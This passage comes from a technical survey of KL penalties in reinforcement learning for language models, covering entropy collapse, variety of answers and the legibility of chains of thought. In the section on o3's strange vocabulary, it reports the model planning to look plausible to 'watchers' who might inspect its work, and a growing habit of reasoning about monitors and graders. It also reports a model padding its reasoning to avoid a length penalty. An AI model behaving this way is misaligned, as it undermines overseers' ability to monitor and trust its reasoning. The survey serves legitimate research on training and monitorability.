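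The small changes these rules allow in each round can add up quickly. Suppose training favours a token that starts with a probability of 0.001. If each round raised that probability to the clipping limit of 1.2 times its previous value, it would pass 0.5 after 35 rounds. It would take 26 rounds at DAPO's looser limit of 1.28, and five at DPPO's limit, which allows an increase of 0.1 per round. Real updates are usually much smaller, but Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and none of these rules limits the total change.

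The Kimi-style loss allows the same kind of drift. With η = 1 and the learned scores from the earlier four-response example, each round that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of the exotic string D against the good answer A by e², or about 7.4. D's probability would still be close to zero after one round and only 0.16% after 10. After 20 rounds it would be over 99.99%, exactly as if the policy had trained once with β = 0.05. A fixed reference with β = 1 would have kept it close to zero however long training went on. In a real run the policy would probably never sample D, but that protection would come from the starting point and the sampling, with very little from the limit on each round.

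## What happens to entropy and variety without the KL penalty?

Without a KL penalty, a policy's entropy usually drops early in training, and its answers to the same question become more alike. Three teams compared runs with and without a small penalty, and all found that the penalty slowed the drop. But other methods can slow it too, and a policy with almost no entropy left can still write good English.

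At a single position in a text, entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over every possible next token and p is the policy's probability for each. If one token is certain, H is 0. If two tokens each have probability 1/2, H is 0.69. e^H is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Researchers usually report the average of H over all the tokens a policy writes. This average can be low even before reinforcement learning, because most words in a sentence leave little choice about the next one.

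### Why training lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms, always with β = 0. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had already made 76% of their eventual improvement. Test performance R roughly followed the curve

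R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, performance rises in a straight line as the number of open options shrinks. It can't go above b − a, the value it reaches when only one option is left. Cui and colleagues therefore see the loss of entropy as a major obstacle to longer training. Since every run had β = 0, their results don't show how much of the loss a KL penalty would have prevented.

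They explain the loss with a covariance. Suppose the policy has one logit for each possible token, and an update changes these logits by small amounts Δz. Entropy then changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p, Δz )

where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. Lei and Baehr (2026), in *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis on the same relation. In the simplest policy-gradient update, a token's Δz is proportional to its probability times its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that are already likely also tend to earn above-average rewards. It rises when likely tokens do badly or unlikely ones do well.

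Entropy can rise and then fall in a single run. In the earlier four-response example, the wrong answer C starts at about 70% and the readable correct answer A at 30%. Training under the correctness rule raises A's probability and lowers C's. Entropy rises as the two become more equal, then falls towards zero once A passes 50% and every update widens the gap.

Real training mostly resembles the second stage, because a pretrained model already assigns high probability to most tokens in a correct answer. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) estimates the entropy change from each token in GRPO runs and finds that decreases consistently outweigh increases. *UloRL* (2025) tests this more directly by no longer training on tokens in correct answers that already had a probability near 1 under the policy. Entropy then rose in all three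 models tested, instead of gradually falling.

The standard KL penalty opposes this pressure, as one can see by splitting it into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π) + β · E[ log π₀(y) ]

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses. The first part rewards the policy for spreading its probability, and the second penalises it for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model. The penalty therefore favours variety, but only among responses the reference model might plausibly produce.

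### Clip-Higher

The DAPO recipe has no KL penalty, so its developers looked for another way to keep entropy up. *DAPO* reports that in their first runs, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

They blamed the clipping rule. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the rule stops training from raising it further. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The rule therefore lets likely tokens become more likely while holding back the unlikely ones that would add variety. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits this explanation.

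Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128. The difference is small in one round but compounds over many. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), removing Clip-Higher made entropy fall to 0.03, or about 1.03 options per token, while the runs that kept it showed no sign of collapse. But it may work better to apply a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, as Cui and colleagues do in their remedy, KL-Cov. According to nano-verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.8 on a set of benchmarks after ordinary GRPO, 47.2 with Clip-Higher and 52.2 with KL-Cov.

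### Runs with and without the penalty

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to answer questions about databases by writing queries, running them and repairing the faulty ones. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. In a second run, they set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell only to 0.20, the model was still learning after step 100, and its final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher than in the first run.

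The training recipe used Clip-Higher with DAPO's limits, and the collapse still happened. But it made only one pass over each batch, so clipping probably had very little effect, and the comparison is close to a test of the KL penalty alone. The comparison also includes only one run of each kind.

The 31-billion-parameter version started with an entropy of just 0.17, so the penalty had less to preserve. Entropy fell to between 0.02 and 0.08, but the schedule with a penalty still gave the best training curve.

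Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, compared four recipes for training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Entropy dropped sharply under GRPO with no KL penalty (β = 0). The other three recipes added a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, Clip-Higher, or an entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy at a target level. All three reduced the collapse to some degree. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with Clip-Higher, which the team found more robust than the entropy bonus. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the collapse.

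The Nvidia team think that DAPO's case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models that haven't been fine-tuned. Their own model already wrote coherent reasoning, so it had less need to move far from its starting point.

Even so, a fixed reference became a problem in long training, because the KL term grew until it dominated the updates. The team therefore reset the reference when scores fell or stopped improving, for example after a sharp drop on programming problems, and training then made progress again. These resets kept a long run going with the penalty in place, but the team didn't test their effect on entropy separately. Each reset also restarted the optimiser (the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes), and some came with new data or settings, so the progress can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

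The KL penalty also didn't guarantee well-formed answers. In the third of the recipe's eight training runs, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team then added a separate penalty for responses that didn't end properly.

The third comparison concerns agents that operate phones and websites. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded each step of an agent's work by comparing it with one recorded human action. If three buttons would all advance the task, only the recorded one earns full credit. The reward is computable but too low for many good actions, and a policy that maximises it learns to copy the recorded choice.

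With and without a KL penalty, the training reward rose almost identically. Without it, entropy fell much further, and scores on separate tests got worse as the training reward went up. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues tried several strengths:

| β | AndroidControl: one attempt | AndroidControl: best of four attempts | AndroidWorld: whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
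| 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

The effect on variety is clearest in the first and last rows. The two models are equally accurate on a single attempt, but three more attempts add 8.2 points without a penalty and 16.3 points at β = 0.05. The policy with the strong penalty evidently produces more varied attempts.

The whole-task results give only limited support for β = 0.001. The AndroidWorld percentages are consistent with a test of about 115 tasks, so the gap between 25.2% and 21.7% is about four tasks. On a set of web pages, the model without a penalty scored slightly higher on one attempt, 43.8% against 42.7%.

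### What a strong penalty costs

Entropy measures variety only indirectly, because two answers can differ in many words and still contain the same solution. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions and wrote programs that identify which one an answer contains. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

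variety = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. If a policy always gives the same solution, the result is 0. If it divides its correct answers equally between two, the result is 0.5.

Variety fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A half-billion-parameter model lost almost all its variety on programming problems. Eight attempts at a problem produced an average of 7.99 different texts before training and 1.00 afterwards. During training, only 1.5% of the groups of answers contained both right and wrong ones, so the policy could learn nothing from the rewards in the other 98.5%.

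D'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the way training favors whichever solution starts out more common. The others eventually stop appearing in the samples, so the reward can't bring them back. A KL penalty can still help at that point, because it lowers the probability of the overused solution and leaves more probability for the others.

They tested penalties from β = 0.001 to β = 0.3 on the half-billion-parameter model. They also tried replay, a method of their own that stores one example of each correct solution the policy finds and keeps training on all of them equally. The results at the strongest penalty differ greatly between two of the tasks:

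| Task and measure | No KL penalty | β = 0.3 | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients for a meal: variety | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Same: solved within eight attempts | 53% | 83% | 80% |
| Algebra (MathIR): variety | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Same: solved within eight attempts | 46% | 21% | 82% |

(The success rates without a penalty are averages of only two runs.)

On the meal task, the starting model already had a variety of 0.91. The strong penalty preserved that variety, and the policy solved more problems than it did without the penalty. On the algebra task, the penalty preserved very little variety and cut the success rate by more than half. The penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model already has, whereas replay can keep a solution that the policy discovers during training.

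The formula for the best policy suggests why a strong penalty can limit improvement so much. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.3, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. A reference model that is right 10% of the time could then lead to a policy that is right 76% of the time, but one that is right 1% of the time could lead to only 22%. When the starting model is weak, a penalty of this size prevents much of the improvement that training is meant to produce.

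### Entropy explosion

Developers can also try to prevent collapse by adding an entropy bonus to the objective. This keeps the part of the KL penalty that rewards spreading probability and drops the part that penalizes text to which the reference model gives low probability. In effect, the bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token the same probability.

Text from such a model would be noise. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy at one position is log 150,000, or 11.9 nats. If the model instead splits its probability equally among ten good next words, the entropy is only 2.3 nats. A policy trained to increase entropy can therefore gain far more of it from nonsense than from sensible alternatives.

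Verma tried the entropy bonus in two successive runs and concluded that no fixed size was stable. If the bonus is too small, entropy collapses anyway, and if it is large enough to overcome the collapse, entropy keeps rising until the model writes incoherent noise. The pressure towards collapse also changes during training, so a bonus that balances it at one point will be too weak or too strong later.

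In *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, the entropy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell on mathematics problems but rose sharply on a mixture of mathematics and code, even though the entropy bonus was the same. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better than the bonus on both. Mistral also tried a KL penalty towards a moving average of the policy's own weights, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand.

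Exploding entropy can severely damage the text. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) prints answers to competition problems from a model whose entropy had exploded and describes them as meaningless. But the problem doesn't always show in benchmark scores. In Liu, Hu and colleagues' *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), a plain entropy bonus made entropy explode late in training on a few dozen examples from the target subject. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still averaged 38.3% on code, compared with 34.6% for ordinary training on the few examples alone.

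Entropy can also surge without a bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports late surges in two small models trained as agents on three kinds of task. The surges came after the reward levelled off, and in one case the reward then dropped abruptly.

DAPO reports that entropy and answer length rose together under GRPO's original loss averaging. That averaging gives a token in a 10,000-token answer a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer, so it punished gibberish in the longest answers too lightly. In this case, rising entropy did accompany worse text, and DAPO fixed this without a KL penalty by giving every token equal weight in the loss.

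### Entropy and human-like text

Policies with the same average entropy can produce very different writing. Suppose one policy puts all its probability on a single token at three positions out of every four, and splits it evenly between two good tokens at the fourth. Its average entropy is 0.69/4, or about 0.17 nats. Another policy gives 99% probability to a sensible token at every position and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000. Its average entropy is also about 0.17 nats, but a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten random tokens.

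Where the entropy occurs therefore matters. In the healthy model that *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* examines, uncertainty is highest at logically important points, such as the start of a new line of reasoning. Average entropy can be high even when the writing becomes more formulaic. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a DAPO run in which words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were common early on. Between steps 80 and 200, the text came to follow rigid patterns built on "so" and "let", which the paper associates with entropy explosion rather than collapse.

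Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, make a similar objection about correctness. There are vastly more ways to be wrong than to be right, so a policy with high entropy may simply be making many different mistakes. They propose counting only the entropy that comes from correct answers:

effective entropy = −Σ r(y) · π(y) · log π(y)

where r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This removes wrong answers from the count, but a garbled answer that ends in the right number still adds to it, so even effective entropy can't show whether people could read the text.

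Low entropy isn't a useful measure of a model's language either. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with worse entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less well. Poor calibration is a fault in a model's behaviour, but its sentences may still be flawless.

D'Aliberti and colleagues found very little variety in leading commercial models too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Any one of these answers would look normal to someone who saw it alone. OpenAI's training recipe is not public, so this result can't count as evidence about the KL penalty.

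## What happens to the language of the reasoning without the KL penalty?

Some models trained by reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards use odd language in their chains of thought, but there is little evidence that a missing KL penalty is the main cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-documented case, mixed English and Chinese even though its training included a penalty. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 is stranger, but OpenAI hasn't published whether its training included one. In experiments on small models, the strangest text came from sampling at a high temperature or from rewarding the policy for diverging from its reference model, which pushes it away much more strongly than dropping the penalty does.

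### What the odd text looks like

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's reasoning as hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The paper attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

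R1-Zero's style also moved far from the starting model's habits in ways that didn't make it harder to read. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The count of a longer list of such words, including "mistake", "however" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold.

Some of o3's vocabulary is harder to follow. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage in which the model plans to look plausible to "watchers", an unusual but clear term that apparently means people who might inspect its work. Another passage reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", which is hard to make sense of.

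*DAPO* reports a different problem, gibberish and repeated words in overlong answers. It attributes them to the way the loss was averaged and does not test whether a KL penalty would have prevented them.

These examples differ in how much of the reasoning a reader loses. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought with junk between complete, correct steps has poor legibility but good coverage, while a fluent one that skips the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage.

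### R1-Zero had a KL penalty

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with β = 0.001 but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its first reference model over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so for most of it the penalty measured distance from a recent version of R1-Zero rather than from the pretrained model. If each of the 26 rounds of 400 steps had reached its optimum, the result would have matched a single round with a β of about 0.00004.

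At this strength, the KL penalty might not have prevented the mixing even with a fixed reference model. Suppose the reference model would switch into Chinese during an English answer one time in 1,000, and the policy does it every time. The log ratio is 6.9, so the penalty for the switch is about 0.007 points. The Chinese text that follows adds almost no penalty, because after the switch the reference model also assigns a high probability to more Chinese. Mixing would therefore increase the total reward if it made a correct answer more than about 0.7 percentage points more likely.

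If mixing languages made no difference to accuracy, the theory predicts that the optimal policy would switch languages no more often than the reference model does when it answers correctly, because answers with equal rewards keep their original relative odds under any positive β. Either mixing helped R1-Zero slightly, training did not reach the optimum, or resetting the reference model let accidental changes build up. After each reset, the penalty discouraged departures from the current amount of mixing rather than the original amount. DeepSeek found that a reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance, which is some evidence that mixing helped.

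A weak penalty with a moving reference therefore didn't prevent language mixing in R1-Zero. DeepSeek didn't report a matching run without the penalty, so we can't tell from this model whether removing it would have made the mixing worse.

Its successor, R1, is easier to read, but the KL penalty doesn't explain the difference because DeepSeek kept the same coefficient and the same schedule of resets. DeepSeek changed other parts of the training. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable chains of thought, added the reward for consistent language, and later used a safety reward model that scored the reasoning as well as the answer. Output from the first stage of reinforcement learning was still sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", and DeepSeek had to filter out mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code before reusing it as training data. Clipping also did little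 to restrain the model in that stage. With a limit of 10, a token's probability could rise to 11 times its old value before clipping took effect, compared with 1.28 times in DAPO.

### Measuring R1's legibility

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to measure illegibility in several models. For R1, he took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder, and sampled three responses to each. GPT-4o then graded the chains of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for Alibaba's QwQ, and about 3.3 for smaller models trained to imitate R1's output.

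The small gap between R1-Zero and R1 is surprising, given how much work DeepSeek had put into making R1 readable. It turned out that the R1 result, at least, was unreliable. R1's weights are public, so several companies host the model, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the test with Jose's code and a different host, Novita:

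| Measure | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Chains scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Chains scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The Targon column comes from Jose's saved data. His paper gives the same average but somewhat different percentages.)

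On the questions where Jose's chains were least legible, with an average score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the gibberish had been a private language that helped the model reason, Targon, which produced more of it, should have given better answers. The most likely explanation is that Targon was not serving the model properly, although there was no longer an official DeepSeek version of R1 to compare against.

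Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He added that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He thinks the Qwen results are probably less affected, but he isn't confident.

So R1 is not good evidence that reinforcement learning turns reasoning into gibberish. The original scores would also have been weak evidence about the KL penalty, because both DeepSeek models were trained with one.

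### Making small models write strangely

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety mentorship programme, comes closest to a direct test. The team took two models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating R1, and trained them further with GRPO on mathematics problems. They used LoRA, so the original network stayed frozen. They varied the sampling temperature, KL coefficient and target response length across experiments. Grok 4 Fast, a language model, rated readability from 0 to 100.

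Temperature had the largest effect on the reasoning itself. To sample at temperature T, a program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which makes unlikely tokens more common when T is above 1. The effect can be abrupt. Take the earlier policy that gives 99% probability to a sensible token and spreads 1% evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000. At T = 1 it picks a junk token 1% of the time. At T = 1.3 that rises to 31%, and at T = 1.5 to 71%. (A real model doesn't spread its leftover probability so evenly, so the true figures would be lower.)

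On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, several runs at temperature 1.5 with a small entropy bonus produced more and more odd tokens while keeping or improving their accuracy. At 1.3, or without the bonus, few or none appeared. In one answer about saving for a phone, the model correctly worked out that 800 − 240 = 560 and 560/80 = 7, but fragments of code and several foreign scripts interrupted the sentences. Some odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across runs with different random seeds.

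On a larger set of problems, the odd tokens appeared at temperature 1.5 even without the entropy bonus. After about 64,000 problems, the model wrote some of them even at temperature 1, so training had changed the policy itself. Many replaced words that carried little meaning. One sentence began "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees", where "FFFFFF" presumably stands for "I". In Emmons and colleagues' terms, legibility fell but coverage did not, because all the arithmetic was still in plain English.

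Temperature also mattered in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team lowered it from 1 to 0.7 because higher values made the text incoherent. This stage also used a KL penalty.

#### Rewarding divergence

The SPAR team tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the negatives of those four values. A negative coefficient rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. If strange reasoning were an easy way to reach high accuracy without the penalty, these runs should have produced it.

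The policies often solved the problem correctly in clear English and then added a lot of junk text. One repeated an exclamation mark and a dollar sign for hundreds of tokens, and another kept reprinting its boxed answer. When the researchers asked about the repeated text, the model restated its solution and never gave a sensible explanation.

The team suggest that this was the easiest way to diverge, which seems right. The reference model is almost certain to stop when an answer is complete, so carrying on is a large departure from its behavior, and by then the trained model has already written the reasoning that earns the correctness reward.

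At a sampling temperature of 0.3, policies trained with negative KL coefficients such as −0.05 often stayed fully legible, even after two passes through the dataset. Training still rewarded divergence, but the policies hardly ever sampled unusual tokens, so there were almost none to reinforce.

These runs don't show what happens when a developer only removes the penalty. The listed coefficients don't include zero, and the write-up gives example texts but no readability score for each coefficient. Training with β = 0 doesn't reward a policy for adding junk for its own sake. The experiment does suggest that small models under strong pressure to leave the reference distribution can do so while keeping their reasoning readable.

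(The team also tested whether the models could avoid the word "determine" when told to. Models with the KL term in both the reward and the loss were slightly more accurate but worse at this than models with it in the loss alone.)

#### Asking for shorter reasoning

The team rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for finishing close to a stated number of tokens. They had hoped these length budgets would produce compressed reasoning that worked but people couldn't read.

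In an early run with budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model cut its responses to the 10-token problems to about 270 tokens, still in ordinary language. It got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% at the 500-token budget, where it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens, the model learned to hit the target exactly with short, clear sentences such as "The answer is 14", but mostly stopped doing any useful working. When the team lowered the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was sometimes incoherent but generally legible.

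A commenter on the project reported a counterexample. They had trained a model to forecast events, and when they added a penalty for straying too far from 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the text drifted into sentences that were grammatical in places but made little sense. The task was too hard for the model, and its reasoning had been getting shorter before then, so it may have been padding its reasoning to avoid the penalty. The commenter had deleted the logs, and only an example remains.

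### Explaining the strange words

Compression is the most natural explanation for o3's vocabulary. 1a3orn describes how a model might start by using a few ordinary words in special senses and end up with a private language that suits its tasks better than English. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found something like this first step. They compared versions of o3 from successive points in a stage of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in that stage, but they became more common and more often referred to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. GPT-5 seems to use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation.

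These words clearly carry meaning, but it isn't obvious that pressure to be brief produced them. "Watchers" is no shorter than "graders". In one test scenario, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. A passage that repeats "illusions" over and over hardly saves space. 1a3orn also objects in the comments that English already has plenty of words for fine distinctions, so a model has little need to invent a code.

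A better test would be to remove the strange text and see whether accuracy falls. If the text helps the model reach the answer, accuracy should fall a lot. Jose tried this with R1, and according to the SPAR write-up, accuracy was much lower without the illegible parts. But the write-up also notes that the model doesn't normally continue from a chain of thought with pieces missing, so accuracy might fall even if those pieces were useless. Jose also sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions legible chains were correct noticeably more or less often than less legible ones.

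#### Habits that do nothing

The strange words could also be by-products of training, since GRPO reinforces the useless words in a correct answer along with the useful ones. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning, it may learn to repeat the word whenever it reasons well.

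Chance alone should produce only a weak effect, since a useless word that is equally common in right and wrong answers is reinforced in the right ones and discouraged in the wrong ones. The habit needs some link with success to spread quickly. Meta's developers seem to have seen this in their Code World Model, a model for programming. In a passage that Schoen quotes under 1a3orn's post, they report that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later when some successful answers contain it, especially on software engineering tasks for agents.

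The SPAR results fit this explanation fairly well, because the odd tokens persisted without appearing to help. But Jose thinks such words can become slightly useful once a model produces them regularly, and a commenter on the SPAR project predicts the same for longer training runs. If so, experiments at different stages of training could produce contradictory results about whether the gibberish matters.

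#### Drift that nothing penalises

Wording could also drift by chance. If "watchers" and "graders" lead to the same answer, only a KL penalty towards a fixed reference makes the objective's value depend on which word the model uses. Without that penalty, small accidental changes in the words' frequency can build up over thousands of updates. In that case, the missing penalty would explain the change in wording.

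The gradual change in o3's vocabulary could be drift, but it would look much the same if the words were useful. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained o3 with a KL penalty, so the change can't be attributed to the lack of one. One reader of 1a3orn's post argued that drift is unlikely under current algorithms because PPO and GRPO discourage departures from the original model, but made an exception for training that replaces the reference model along the way. R1-Zero was trained that way, and recipes such as DAPO have no KL term at all.

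The missing experiment is to train the same reasoning model for thousands of steps, once with β = 0 and once with a small β towards a fixed reference, and have people read the chains of thought from both runs. The studies here either measured accuracy and entropy but not legibility, or measured legibility but had no run with β = 0.

#### Later safety training

Safety training could have turned a few odd words in o3's reasoning into the long loops of repeated words that 1a3orn quotes. OpenAI gave o3 this training, which included imitating example chains of thought, after training it for capabilities. In the excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya publish from late in the capabilities stage, o3 already writes that people "can inspect vantage of conversation" and uses the phrase "makes illusions". The sentences are clumsy, but they follow a line of argument and don't contain the long loops.

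The idea is tentative because a handful of excerpts can't show how common the loops were before and after. Imitating example chains of thought had the opposite effect at DeepSeek, where it helped make R1 more readable than R1-Zero, so the result presumably depends on the examples. Safety training also can't explain why "watchers" and "scoreboard" became common in the first place.

### How readable is the reasoning of newer models?

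Recent evidence points to terse reasoning more than to gibberish. The UK's AI Security Institute examined Astra's raw chains of thought for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and found them more compressed than those of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The text is generally understandable, but unclear phrases are more frequent than before. The institute expects that some of these phrases, though not all, would make sense with the right context. It tested only single exchanges, and has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a longer task.

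This supports the compression explanation more than the small SPAR models did. It provides little evidence about the KL penalty, because OpenAI's training recipe for Astra isn't public either.

Readable reasoning in other new models doesn't show that a pure correctness reward leaves language intact, because a learned grader may have rewarded readability by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that, in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, the language models that graded answers could also see the chains of thought. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that sees garbled reasoning may give the answer a lower score, even if nobody asked it to judge the reasoning.

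## What keeps a policy close when there is neither a KL penalty nor a learned reward?

The policy probably stays close mainly because of where it starts. It begins as a fluent model and learns from its own samples, and training puts little pressure on its wording because wording usually has little effect on whether an answer is correct. Experiments with β = 0 support this explanation for short training runs on narrow tasks. But nothing in this mechanism pulls a policy back after it has drifted, and the evidence is weaker for long training runs and for tasks with many turns.

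### Why a correctness reward hardly changes the wording

Suppose that at some point in a solution the policy writes "so" with probability p and "therefore" otherwise. Its final answer is correct with probability a₁ after "so" and a₂ after "therefore". If a single logit controls the choice, the slope of the average reward with respect to that logit is

p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)

If the choice between the two words doesn't affect correctness, the slope is zero. If p = 0.7 and "so" leads to a correct answer one percentage point more often, the slope is 0.0021. If the choice is instead between two methods of solving the problem, one of which works 80% of the time and the other 10%, the slope at the same p is 0.147. That is 70 times as large, so training changes the method much faster than the wording.

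This is only the average effect, so wording can still drift by chance at β = 0.

Getting the answer right doesn't require strange text either. If the reference model is correct one time in 1,000, the closest policy that is always correct has a KL divergence of −log 0.001, or about 6.9, from it. That is the same as the total for three tokens that each had a probability of 1 in 10, and far less than the roughly 500 for the 100 random symbols in the earlier arithmetic.

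A policy also has to sample strange text before training can reinforce it, which SPAR's low-temperature policies rarely did.

Small updates help too. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DAPO's method and no KL penalty, using a learning rate of one millionth for between 150 and 320 steps. They prove that if clipping keeps every token's probability ratio within the permitted range, it also limits the KL divergence of each update, even at β = 0. The basic guarantee is weak, because a clipping limit of 0.2 allows a divergence of about 0.22 per token, or 2,200 for a 10,000-token answer. They also derive a tighter bound, but it holds only if the steps are already small.

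### On-policy training and nearby solutions

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the most detailed case for an implicit anchor. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, either by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty (β = 0) or by supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics and chemistry, supervised fine-tuning meant imitating correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task.

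They then tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, the models reached similar accuracy but lost much more of their existing ability. The same contrast appeared when a robot-control model learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers.

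Benchmark scores don't measure fluency, but another of their tests comes slightly closer. They gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original and trained models and compared which paragraphs each model represented internally as similar. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original, the reinforcement-trained model scored 0.94 and the fine-tuned one 0.56. Reinforcement learning on a narrow task had evidently left the model's handling of ordinary text mostly intact.

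#### The digit experiment

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to train to convergence hundreds of times. The network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and must output a label of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, just as an answer can be worded correctly in many ways. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothing together. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

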